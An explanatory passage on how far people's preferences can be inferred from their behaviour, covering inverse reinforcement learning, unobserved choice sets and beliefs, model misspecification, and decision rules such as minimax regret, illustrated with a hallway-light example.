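Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, find the beliefs that best explain how someone acts in tasks whose rewards they already know, then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks. Their method could in principle learn the beliefs without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the problem too hard.

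A single known task isn't enough either. If the task is to reach a target, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything the person did. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or assume that people expect results that are possible in the real world but may be mistaken about which action produces them. In simulations, a standard method failed to learn the rewards of people with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the beliefs inferred by their method.

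They also asked 12 people to play a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players' inferred beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the true physics did. The program used those beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, then replaced the player's action with one that would actually take the spacecraft there.

The same idea can work when the observer sees only the light. Suppose someone pays the second resident a bonus worth four units for each dark morning. If the resident thinks the timer works on 90% of mornings, the bonus adds only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the net value of pressing. The pressing rate rises from 38% to 48%, and the share of dark mornings from 44% to 53%. If the resident instead knew the wiring and had little desire for darkness, the bonus would add 3.6 units, and the hallway would be dark on 96% of mornings. The observer can tell a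 mistaken belief about the timer from a weak desire for darkness, but only if they know how much the bonus is worth to the resident.

### Information that the observer never saw

People may also know something that the observer doesn't. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose one treatment for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another for everyone else. If the hospital's data leave out blood pressure, an observer using a standard method may conclude that the second treatment is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, even though the same data also fit doctors who made no mistakes.

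The researchers assume that the doctors chose well, and calculate how much missing information would explain their choices. Their method first finds the one reward that best explains the treatment of all the patients. It then keeps that reward fixed and adds the smallest adjustments for individual patients that account for the remaining decisions. In tests with artificial data, larger adjustments corresponded to more missing information. The researchers also applied the method to intensive care records. The adjustments indicate how much information may be missing, but not what it was. Someone who trusted the data more than the doctors could still attribute the same decisions to error.

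Missing information can mislead observers of outcomes and observers of choices in different directions. Suppose the timer works on half of mornings, and a lamp shows the resident in advance whether it will. With b = 5 and c = 1, the resident presses on 27% of mornings when the timer is going to work and on 98% when it isn't, or 63% overall. An observer who had a complete log of the presses but didn't know about the lamp would calculate that b is about 3 instead of 5.

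An observer who sees only the hallway would find it dark on 99% of mornings and conclude that the resident presses on 98% of mornings and that b is 10, twice the true value. The resident needs fewer presses than that because they mostly press on mornings when the timer won't work. The electrician's figures are right on average, but the mixture equation requires the timer's success rate on mornings when the resident doesn't press, and the lamp makes that rate much higher than average.

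### Unwanted or unavailable?

A hallway may be lit every morning because the resident likes it that way, or because the switch is behind a locked door. The set of options open to someone is their *choice set*, and researchers often don't know it even when they can see what the person chose. A consumer may never have heard of a product that was for sale, or a doctor may have offered a patient only two of the area's hospitals.

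*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem using car insurance. A *deductible* is the part of a claim that the customer pays before the insurer pays the rest. Suppose a household with a 10% yearly chance of a claim chooses a 250-dollar deductible, which costs 60 dollars a year more than a 500-dollar one. The lower deductible saves the household only 25 dollars a year on average, so an economist would normally infer that it strongly dislikes risk. But if nobody told the household about the 500-dollar option, its choice doesn't show that it would have turned that option down.

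Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each household considers some minimum number of options. If there are five deductibles and a household considers at least three, at most two are missing, so it can't end up with anything worse than its third favourite. For any proposed mix of preferences, this limits how many households could choose each deductible. They keep every mix compatible with the actual choices. They don't have to assume anything about why some options are missing, which matters because cautious households may well consider different options from bold ones.

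They applied the method to more than 100,000 households that first bought policies from a large American insurer between 1998 and 2007, assuming that each household chose from at least three options. The lowest level of risk aversion that fitted the data was well below the usual estimates. The data ruled out the preferences estimated by a standard model in which every household considers every deductible. They calculated that the choices of at least 80% of households could be explained only by limited choice sets, and that missing options may have cost households as much as 25% of what the average household spent on collision cover.

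The 80% figure depends on the assumptions that households maximise expected utility and that their aversion to risk has a particular form. Other economists explain unusually cautious insurance choices by assuming that people evaluate risks in some way other than expected utility. Choices alone may not show whether a household never considered the higher deductible or considered it but evaluated the risk in one of these other ways.

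With stronger assumptions, researchers can identify preferences exactly. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a method that uses a characteristic, such as a household's risk of an insurance claim, that affects how much each option is worth but not which options people consider. If the characteristic varies enough, some households will want the lowest deductible they can get. Researchers can use those households' choices to work out which deductibles people consider, and then infer the other households' preferences from their choices.

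### What repeated choices reveal

Watching the same person choose several times can also help. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) studies shoppers who repeatedly buy breakfast cereal. Someone who keeps switching between two brands probably considers only those two, while someone who buys three must have a larger choice set. The paper proves that such records can identify how common each choice set is and how people choose within it.

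The method requires at least three purchases by each person from a choice set that stays the same. Those purchases must be independent once the choice set and other known facts are fixed. Different choice sets must produce linearly independent patterns of purchases, much as hidden actions must have linearly independent effects. Ten brands allow 1,023 choice sets, so with short records the method also requires assuming that only a few of them occur. In data on American households, ignoring differences in choice sets biased estimates of how buyers respond to prices.

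The result also assumes that people sometimes choose each option in their choice set. Suppose a hallway without a timer is lit on thirty mornings in a row. If a resident pressed the switch 20% of the time, the probability of such a run would be only 0.12%, so a locked door would be a reasonable explanation. If they pressed it 1% of the time, the probability would be 74%. If someone would never press the switch, no number of mornings could show whether they are able to. Aguiar and Kashaev acknowledge that an option nobody chooses may be unavailable or always worse than another, and they rule out the second possibility by assumption.

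### The perfect maximiser and the perfect minimiser

So far, we have assumed that people usually pick the option that seems better to them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They split behaviour into a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. A perfect maximiser and someone who gives in to temptation have different planners. The observer knows the policy π and must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

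Every reward belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Suppose a resident always turns the light off and never turns it on. Here are three explanations:

| What the resident wants | How the resident chooses |
|---|---|
| Darkness | Always does what brings the most of what they want |
| Light | Always does what brings the least of what they want |
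| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit regardless of what they want |

The second row is the mirror image of the first. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel, so −p with the reward −R produces the same policy as p with R. Under softmax choice, replacing p with −p means making σ negative. If b, c and σ all change sign, then (b(m1−m0) − c)/σ stays the same, and so does the pressing rate.

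Watching the resident in another environment can't settle the matter, because a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R behave identically in every environment. When a worn switch revealed that one of two residents cared about pressing, the observer already knew that both were softmax choosers.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a helper that has to act without knowing the reward. They cite an earlier theorem that, whatever the helper does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

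### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help rule out the minimiser, however absurd it seems. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

A planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour can't be much simpler than the person's policy, because a short program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into a bad explanation. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns the observed policy. Another gives one unit of reward for whatever the person did and assumes they maximise it. Both are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of the true reward and having the planner reverse it back also fits the behaviour,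 and this explanation is about as simple as the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true explanation to be more complicated than these explanations, because it has to describe people's actual biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also have to include answers to disputed questions, such as which choices in a famous puzzle about gambling are rational.

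They prove the results about the simple pairs and the mirror image for programming languages in which the necessary operations are short. They conjecture that the true pair is more complicated, based on examples and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity wouldn't distinguish the true pair from its mirror image.

The choice between two explanations with identical predictions matters for preferences because people also use preferences to decide what to do for someone. A guest who wanted to please the resident would turn the light off under the first explanation in the table and on under the second. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by Armstrong, describes physics as a case where either of two such theories would serve equally well.

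### Assuming some rationality

The simplest reply is to assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which excludes the minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observers need an assumption like this. They call it a *normative assumption* because it concerns what counts as acting well, which observations of behaviour can't establish. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that we share such assumptions.

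A weak assumption leaves many questions open, however, such as how far smoking reflects the preferences of a smoker who says they want to quit. Researchers can make more specific assumptions by including particular biases in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly afterwards. Someone who discounts this way may take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30.

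In one example, a simulated person eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random mistakes infers a preference for doughnuts. A second model also allows for the possibility that the person was heading for the café and gave in to temptation on the way. It assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. That probability depends on the model's starting assumptions, and it rises if the model treats very noisy choices as less likely.

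False beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from behavior. A person who takes a long route to the café may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model allows for both explanations.

Evans and colleagues also showed similar routes to 120 people, who had already seen two trips suggesting a preference for the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. This supports the idea that people share assumptions about how others go wrong, but it can't show that those assumptions are right, because the person on the map was simulated.

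Other researchers have tried to learn the biases from data. Shah and others tried this in a separate 2019 study, learning the planner and the reward in two steps. They concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Tasks with known rewards, like those Reddy and colleagues used, make it easier to learn how someone plans, but only if we assume that the person wants to succeed at them.

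The observer could ask the resident what they want. The answer is often good evidence, but speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. A perfect minimiser who wanted the light on would say they wanted it off if saying so made darkness more likely. To learn from the answer, the observer has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

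### How much do small errors matter?

No model of human choice is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct model may not give nearly correct preferences. If the inferred reward must rank every possible policy correctly, two common versions of the softmax model tolerate only one kind of error, a wrong value of σ or its equivalent, which just rescales the reward. Under the same requirement, a model that assumes perfect maximisation tolerates no errors.

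Even a slightly wrong discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the true β is 0.9 for the resident who presses half the time in both states, but the observer assumes 0.89. As before, the observer can choose any value function v and find a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. But with the wrong β, the discounted values don't fully cancel, and the inferred reward contains an extra 0.01 × v(next). The resident may be indifferent between dark and lit, but if v is 1,000 for dark and zero for lit, the inferred reward amounts to a bonus of ten units for every step that ends in darkness. If v is −1,000 for dark instead, it amounts to a penalty of ten.

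A wrong transition law has a similar effect. Suppose the observer thinks the switch works half the time, and infers that the resident gains 1,000 units when a press succeeds and loses 1,000 when it fails. These average to zero, which fits a resident who is indifferent to pressing. If the switch actually works 51% of the time, the same rewards average a gain of 20 units per press. Skalse and Abate show that this sensitivity affects any model in which only the expected reward of each action matters.

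These examples rely on rewards that the observer could rule out by assuming more about what people want. If the resident cares only about whether the hallway is dark, no value function is free to vary and magnify the error. For the resident who leaves a dark hallway alone 80% of the time and presses the switch 80% of the time when it is lit, changing β from 0.9 to 0.89 raises the extra value of a dark step only from 1.54 to 1.56.

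Skalse and Abate also study models that predict behaviour almost correctly. A small error in the predicted policy is harmless only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different policies. None of the standard models meets this condition, because people with weak but opposite preferences behave almost alike. Suppose pressing takes no effort and fully controls the light, and the resident very slightly prefers darkness (b = 0.02). They would press on 50.5% of mornings if they always remembered the switch, but they forget it 2% of the time, so they press on 49.5%. An observer whose model leaves out forgetting will conclude that the resident slightly prefers the light on, and more data will make the observer more confident of this.

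Here, the same forgetfulness causes less error when the preference is stronger. If b is 1, it lowers the observer's estimate only to 0.93. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which Chan and co-workers found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Mistakes about choice sets can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and co-workers found cases in which such mistakes were catastrophic.

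## When is partial knowledge of preferences enough to act on?

Suppose a guest is deciding whether to turn off the hallway light for the resident, and knows only that b, the value of a dark hallway, lies between 0.25 and 1.37, as the stricter limit on the timer implied. The resident prefers darkness at every value in that range, so the guest should turn off the light, and learning the exact value wouldn't change that. The looser limit gave a range of −0.41 to 1.37, which includes negative values, so the resident might want the light left on.

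A task tolerates the ambiguity in some data if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the task. Skalse and colleagues call this property *ambiguity tolerance*. Whether an observer knows enough about someone's preferences therefore depends on what the observer wants to use that knowledge for.

### Helping in the same environment

A full record of a softmax chooser's actions does not settle potential shaping or redistribution over next states, but neither changes which policy is best in the environment where the observer made the record. For example, the resident leaves the hallway alone 80% of the time when it is dark and presses the switch 80% of the time when it is lit. Under every reward that fits these habits, the best policy is to do both every time. A helper who took over the switch could therefore serve the resident better than the resident does, without knowing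 which of those rewards is the true one.

Most of the sources of information that Skalse and colleagues compare are good enough for this task. An exception is a person's error-free ranking of possible courses of events. Someone who always ranks a dark hallway above a dim one, and a dim one above a bright one, hasn't shown whether they would take a dim hallway over an even chance of dark or bright. A helper needs to know this when the results of its actions are uncertain.

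Outcome data can fail this test even in the original hallway, because the three accounts of the 60% dark mornings differ on whether pressing the switch is worth the resident's effort. A helper who knows how the switch and the timer work doesn't have this problem.

### Why the same knowledge can fail elsewhere

The resident who presses half the time in both states shows how a change in the environment can remove this protection. Their habits fit a reward that makes a dark hallway worth ten units more than a lit one, but also one that makes it worth ten units less. This ambiguity doesn't matter in the original hallway, because under either reward all plans that start from the same state are equally good.

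Now suppose the switch wears out and works only half the time. Under the reward that favours darkness, pressing in a dark hallway is as pleasant as before but ends the darkness only half the time, so the best plan is to press whenever the hallway is dark and never when it is lit. Under the other reward, the best plan is the reverse. If a helper followed the wrong plan, the resident would lose about eight units of reward in total, whether the hallway started dark or lit.

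Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. However we assign numbers to the combinations of state and action whose effects have changed, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and has those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment.

The proof uses two equations. Suppose the switch originally works half the time and a press is worth one unit on average. Let x be the reward when a press succeeds and y the reward when it fails, so that 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. After a repair the switch works 75% of the time, and a press is worth 0.75x + 0.25y on average. The rewards x = 199 and y = −197 satisfy the first equation and make a press worth 100 after the repair. The rewards x = −201 and y = 203 also satisfy it, but make a press worth −100. The two equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are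 never multiples of each other.

The theorem therefore applies to small changes too, such as the gap between a simulator and the real world, but smaller changes require more extreme rewards. If the repair raised the switch's reliability only from 50% to 51%, x and y would have to differ by 9,900 units to make a press worth 100. An observer who assumes that success and failure never differ by more than ten units can conclude that this repair changes the value of a press by at most 0.1.

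The result also depends on letting rewards refer to the next state. If they depend only on the present state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues note that some potential shaping usually remains, and the worn switch example shows that it can still mislead a helper, though the possible errors are more limited. Under every reward of this kind that fits the 50/50 resident, pressing the worn switch loses as much in a lit hallway as it gains in a dark one. The stronger theorem allows rewards that make pressing worthwhile in both.

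If the resident cares only about whether the hallway is dark, the ambiguity disappears, and a helper can apply the reward inferred in the original hallway to any switch.

### Which predictions survive

Economists usually want to predict what people will do after a change, such as a new tax. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call such a prediction identified if every set of preferences that fits the data implies the same response. They assume that the analyst sees people's actions and knows the discount factor and the distribution of passing tastes, then work out which predictions are identified:

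| Change | Is the response identified? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to some rewards | Yes |
| Removing an option without altering what the others do | Yes |
| Adding an option | Only if its reward and effects are suitable mixtures of existing ones |
| Changing some rewards by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Changing what the actions do | Generally not, unless the analyst can restrict the form of the rewards |

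The two 50/50 residents from the earlier comparison, one indifferent and one who values darkness at ten units, respond identically to an added amount but differently to a percentage change. If someone pays them one unit for every press, both will press 73% of the time, because the payment adds the same amount to two rewards that already produced the same behaviour. If someone instead makes pressing in a lit hallway 10% less unpleasant, the indifferent resident's reward for it rises by 0.07, from −0.69 to −0.62, while the other's rises by 0.97, from −9.69 to −8.72. An analyst who can't tell which resident is which therefore can't predict how either will respond to the percentage change.

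Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much this can matter by simulating a firm that decides each year whether to operate in a market. Entering costs 9 units, staying has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving brings in 10 from selling equipment. An analyst who sees only the firm's decisions and operating profits can't recover all three numbers, so analysts usually set one of them to zero. When demand is low, a firm outside the market enters 73% of the time. The government then either pays 0.9 units towards entry or covers 10% of the entry cost, which is the same amount for the real firm because its entry cost is 9.

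| What the analyst assumes | Inferred entry cost | Predicted entry after a payment of 0.9 | Predicted entry after a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true values | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Equipment sells for nothing | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| No fixed cost | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

All three rows fit the firm's past decisions equally well. In the middle row, the analyst concludes that the firm enjoys entering, so cutting the "cost" by 10% works like a tax.

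A correct prediction of behaviour may still not show whether people are better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that showing this requires a further condition. Adding a known amount satisfies that condition, so all three analysts in this example would also agree on how much the firm gains from the payment.

### Crops and a fertiliser tax

They found the same pattern in records of American farmland. Each year an owner plants crops or uses the field for something else, such as pasture, hay or a year of rest. The records show how each field was used, but they aren't enough to determine all the costs of switching between uses. One version of the model sets the switching costs of not planting to zero, as earlier work did. The other doesn't need that assumption because it uses the resale price of land to measure what a field is worth to its owner.

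In the version that sets some costs to zero, the estimated cost of planting averages $722 an acre on a field that had crops the year before and $2,584 after a year without them. In the version that uses land prices, the estimates are $1,229 and $1,119, which makes more sense if a year of rest restores the soil. A statistical test rejects setting those costs to zero, although the test assumes that resale prices reflect what owners think their land is worth.

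Kalouptsidi and colleagues then used both versions to answer two questions. The first was how much more land farmers would plant in the long run if the returns from crops rose permanently by 10%. Both versions give an elasticity of 0.57, which means an increase of nearly 6%. The data identify how strongly owners respond to returns, so this change resembles adding a known amount.

The other question concerned a tax on fertiliser, which would make it more expensive to plant crops year after year. They modelled the tax by raising the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of a year's rest. The version with land prices predicts less cropland, as expected. The version with zero costs predicts more, because it misses the benefit of resting the soil and treats the tax as a subsidy. The reported effects are −0.16 and 0.32. The paper's text describes the second as a 32% increase, but a note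 to the results describes both figures as percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. On either reading, the two versions predict opposite effects.

When the data don't determine a prediction exactly, an analyst may still be able to bound it. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the narrowest possible bounds in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. If the prediction is a single number, such as an average gain in welfare, the bounds form an interval.

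### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict its choices in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that choose the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of the world. The paper assumes that this model correctly predicts the results of actions in the environment where the observer watched the system, but the observer doesn't know what the model predicts elsewhere.

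Their example is a system that chooses between two treatments. Its utility is 1 if a patient does well and 0 otherwise. The data show how patients fare under each treatment:

| Treatment | Good blood pressure, does well | Good blood pressure, does badly | Poor blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 60% |

With either treatment, a third of the patients with poor blood pressure do well. Overall, 40% of patients do well with A and 60% with B, so the system chooses B.

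A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Under treatment B, the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway still do well. Nobody has seen how the other 60% do once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so the share of patients who do well could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Under treatment A, by the same reasoning, it could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The expected utility of B minus that of A lies between −0.4 (0.4 − 0.8) and 0.8 (1 − 0.2), so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

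Patients who already had good blood pressure may also exercise more or take better care of themselves, so a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure may not make everyone respond as those patients did. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both match the original data exactly. In the first, when everyone's blood pressure is good, 20% of patients do well under A and 80% under B, so a system with that model would choose B. In the second, 80% do well under A and 40% under B, so a system with that model would choose A.

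The calculation applies Manski's treatment of missing data to the predictions of the system's model. As with the faulty camera, the interval is narrower when less is missing. If 90% of the original patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would help 90% to 100% of patients and A 45% to 55%, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds are exact for changes of this kind, so whenever the intervals don't settle which treatment the system would choose, each choice is supported by at least one model that fits the data.

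Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's model may be slightly wrong about the original patients, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the range becomes about −0.55 to 0.88. If the system knows that something about the patients has changed but the observer doesn't know how, the range is −1 to 1, and past behaviour no longer rules out anything.

This observer knows which treatment each patient received, how each patient fared and how the system values the result. With outcome data alone, they would know only how many patients did well, and would also have to infer the treatments and the system's goal.

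### Choosing when preferences conflict

The range from −0.41 to 1.37 depends on the assumption that pressing takes no effort. Suppose a device could switch off a lit hallway light automatically at no cost. What should it do?

One rule, called *maximin*, is to choose the action whose worst possible result is best. Another, *minimax regret*, compares each action with the best one available. *Regret* is the amount by which an action falls short of the best action for the true preferences, and the rule picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret. If we set the value of a lit hallway to zero, the possibilities are:

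| Action | Result if b = −0.41 | Result if b = 1.37 | Worst result | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the light on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Switch it off | −0.41 | 1.37 | −0.41 | 0.41 |

The device should leave the light on under maximin, since switching it off might make the resident worse off. But it should switch the light off under minimax regret, because the resident could lose more than three times as much if it wrongly leaves the light on as if it wrongly switches it off.

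Maximin's recommendation here depends on which option we assign a value of zero. The data concern only the difference between dark and lit, so we could also set the value of a dark hallway to zero and that of a lit one to −b. Switching off then always gives zero, while leaving the light on could give −1.37, so maximin recommends switching off, even though nothing about the resident has changed. Minimax regret gives the same recommendation either way, because regret depends only on differences between actions under the same preferences. Someone who uses maximin needs a reason for treating one option as neutral, for example that the resident never agreed to have a device.

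The device could also switch off the light on a random 77% of mornings. The expected regret would then be about 0.32 at both ends of the range, which is lower than the worst expected regret from always switching it off. This may be a sensible hedge for a device that serves many hallways, but a resident might find it maddening.

A person who could assign probabilities to the values of b would not need either rule. If all values in the range were equally likely, the average would be 0.48 and the device should switch off the light. But the identified set does not provide these probabilities, so in this case they would come from the person's own judgement.

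### Decisions that allow for every reward

Algorithms that learn rewards usually ignore this problem. They find one reward that fits the data, then act as if it were true. In the hallway, an algorithm that happened to settle on b = −0.2 would leave the light on, and a resident with b = 1.37 would bear the cost. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering the whole set of rewards that fit and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss:

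choice = argmin over x of [ max over r of loss(r, x) ]

Here x ranges over the possible answers and r over the rewards that fit the data. If the learner must choose a policy, the loss is how much less reward that policy earns than the best one, and the rule is minimax regret.

A test of the idea uses a simulated road where a driver, Alice, passes balls, squares and triangles. The learner estimates how much better she likes always steering right than always steering left, using six pieces of evidence that include a demonstration and several comparisons. Among the rewards that fit this evidence, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

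The worst-case error is as useful as the estimate. Here the error is so large that the learner can't tell which way Alice would rather steer, and a designer who needs to know should collect more evidence. Lazzati and Metelli give the same advice, because even the choice with the smallest worst-case loss may have an unacceptable one. Their algorithm handles only comparisons between two policies, and it needs only the highest and lowest possible answers to make them.

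The safest estimate, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case error, may be one that can't be true. In the building with shared wiring, without the assumption that pressing helps, the observer can conclude only that one resident pressed either on at most 25% of mornings or on at least 75%. The safest estimate is then 50%, which the observer knows is false.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that when there are very many states, no method can efficiently learn the set of all rewards that would make someone's behaviour optimal, even if rewards and transitions have a simple linear form. They propose instead to grade each reward by how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible under it. If a resident with a perfect switch and no timer darkens the hallway on 60% of mornings, a reward of one unit for darkness has a shortfall of 0.4, and a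 penalty of one unit has a shortfall of 0.6. This grading makes the calculation manageable, but a reward of zero always has no shortfall, so indifference still explains any behaviour.

### Asking, and keeping the choice open

The device could ask the resident. If the answer reliably shows whether b is positive, the only remaining drawback is the nuisance of the question. Under minimax regret, asking is better than always switching off the light if that nuisance is less than 0.41 units. One answer can also serve for many mornings, and over a hundred mornings, always switching off could leave the resident 41 units worse off. With the stricter limit on the timer, asking would be pointless, because the device should switch off the light whatever the answer.

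What to ask depends on the decision. If switching off the light costs nothing, the device needs only the sign of b. If switching it off used half a unit's worth of electricity, the device would need to know whether b was above 0.5, and a yes to "Do you prefer the hallway dark?" wouldn't show that. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons can in principle also reveal how strong preferences are. Suppose people compare a single event with nothing happening, and their mistakes follow the softmax model. If they choose the event 80% of the time, it is worth log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 units of noise. Getting that number requires asking the same question many times, and it is correct only if the mistakes follow the model.

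The device can also learn what the resident prefers by acting in a way that the resident can undo. Suppose it switches off the light each morning but leaves the wall switch working, and turning the light back on takes no effort. Under softmax choice, a resident with b = −0.41 would turn it back on about 60% of the time, and one with b = 1.37 about 20% of the time. Over ten mornings, the expected number of reversals is about six for the first resident and two for the second. If b is close to zero, the reversals won't clearly show its sign, but a wrong decision would then matter very little to the resident.

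If the device instead disconnected the lamp, a resident who dislikes the dark would lose 0.41 units every morning and would have no way to show it. An action that can't be undone needs stronger evidence because a mistake lasts longer and may prevent the behaviour that would have revealed it.

A trial of this kind is informative only if the resident notices the change, can reach the switch and knows that it still works. Otherwise, a hallway that stays dark may be mistaken for consent. Avoiding all change also has drawbacks, since the cautious robots that protected Alice's surroundings by default never picked the apples she wanted. Someone also has to know which actions can be reversed in that environment, and records of past outcomes may not show this.
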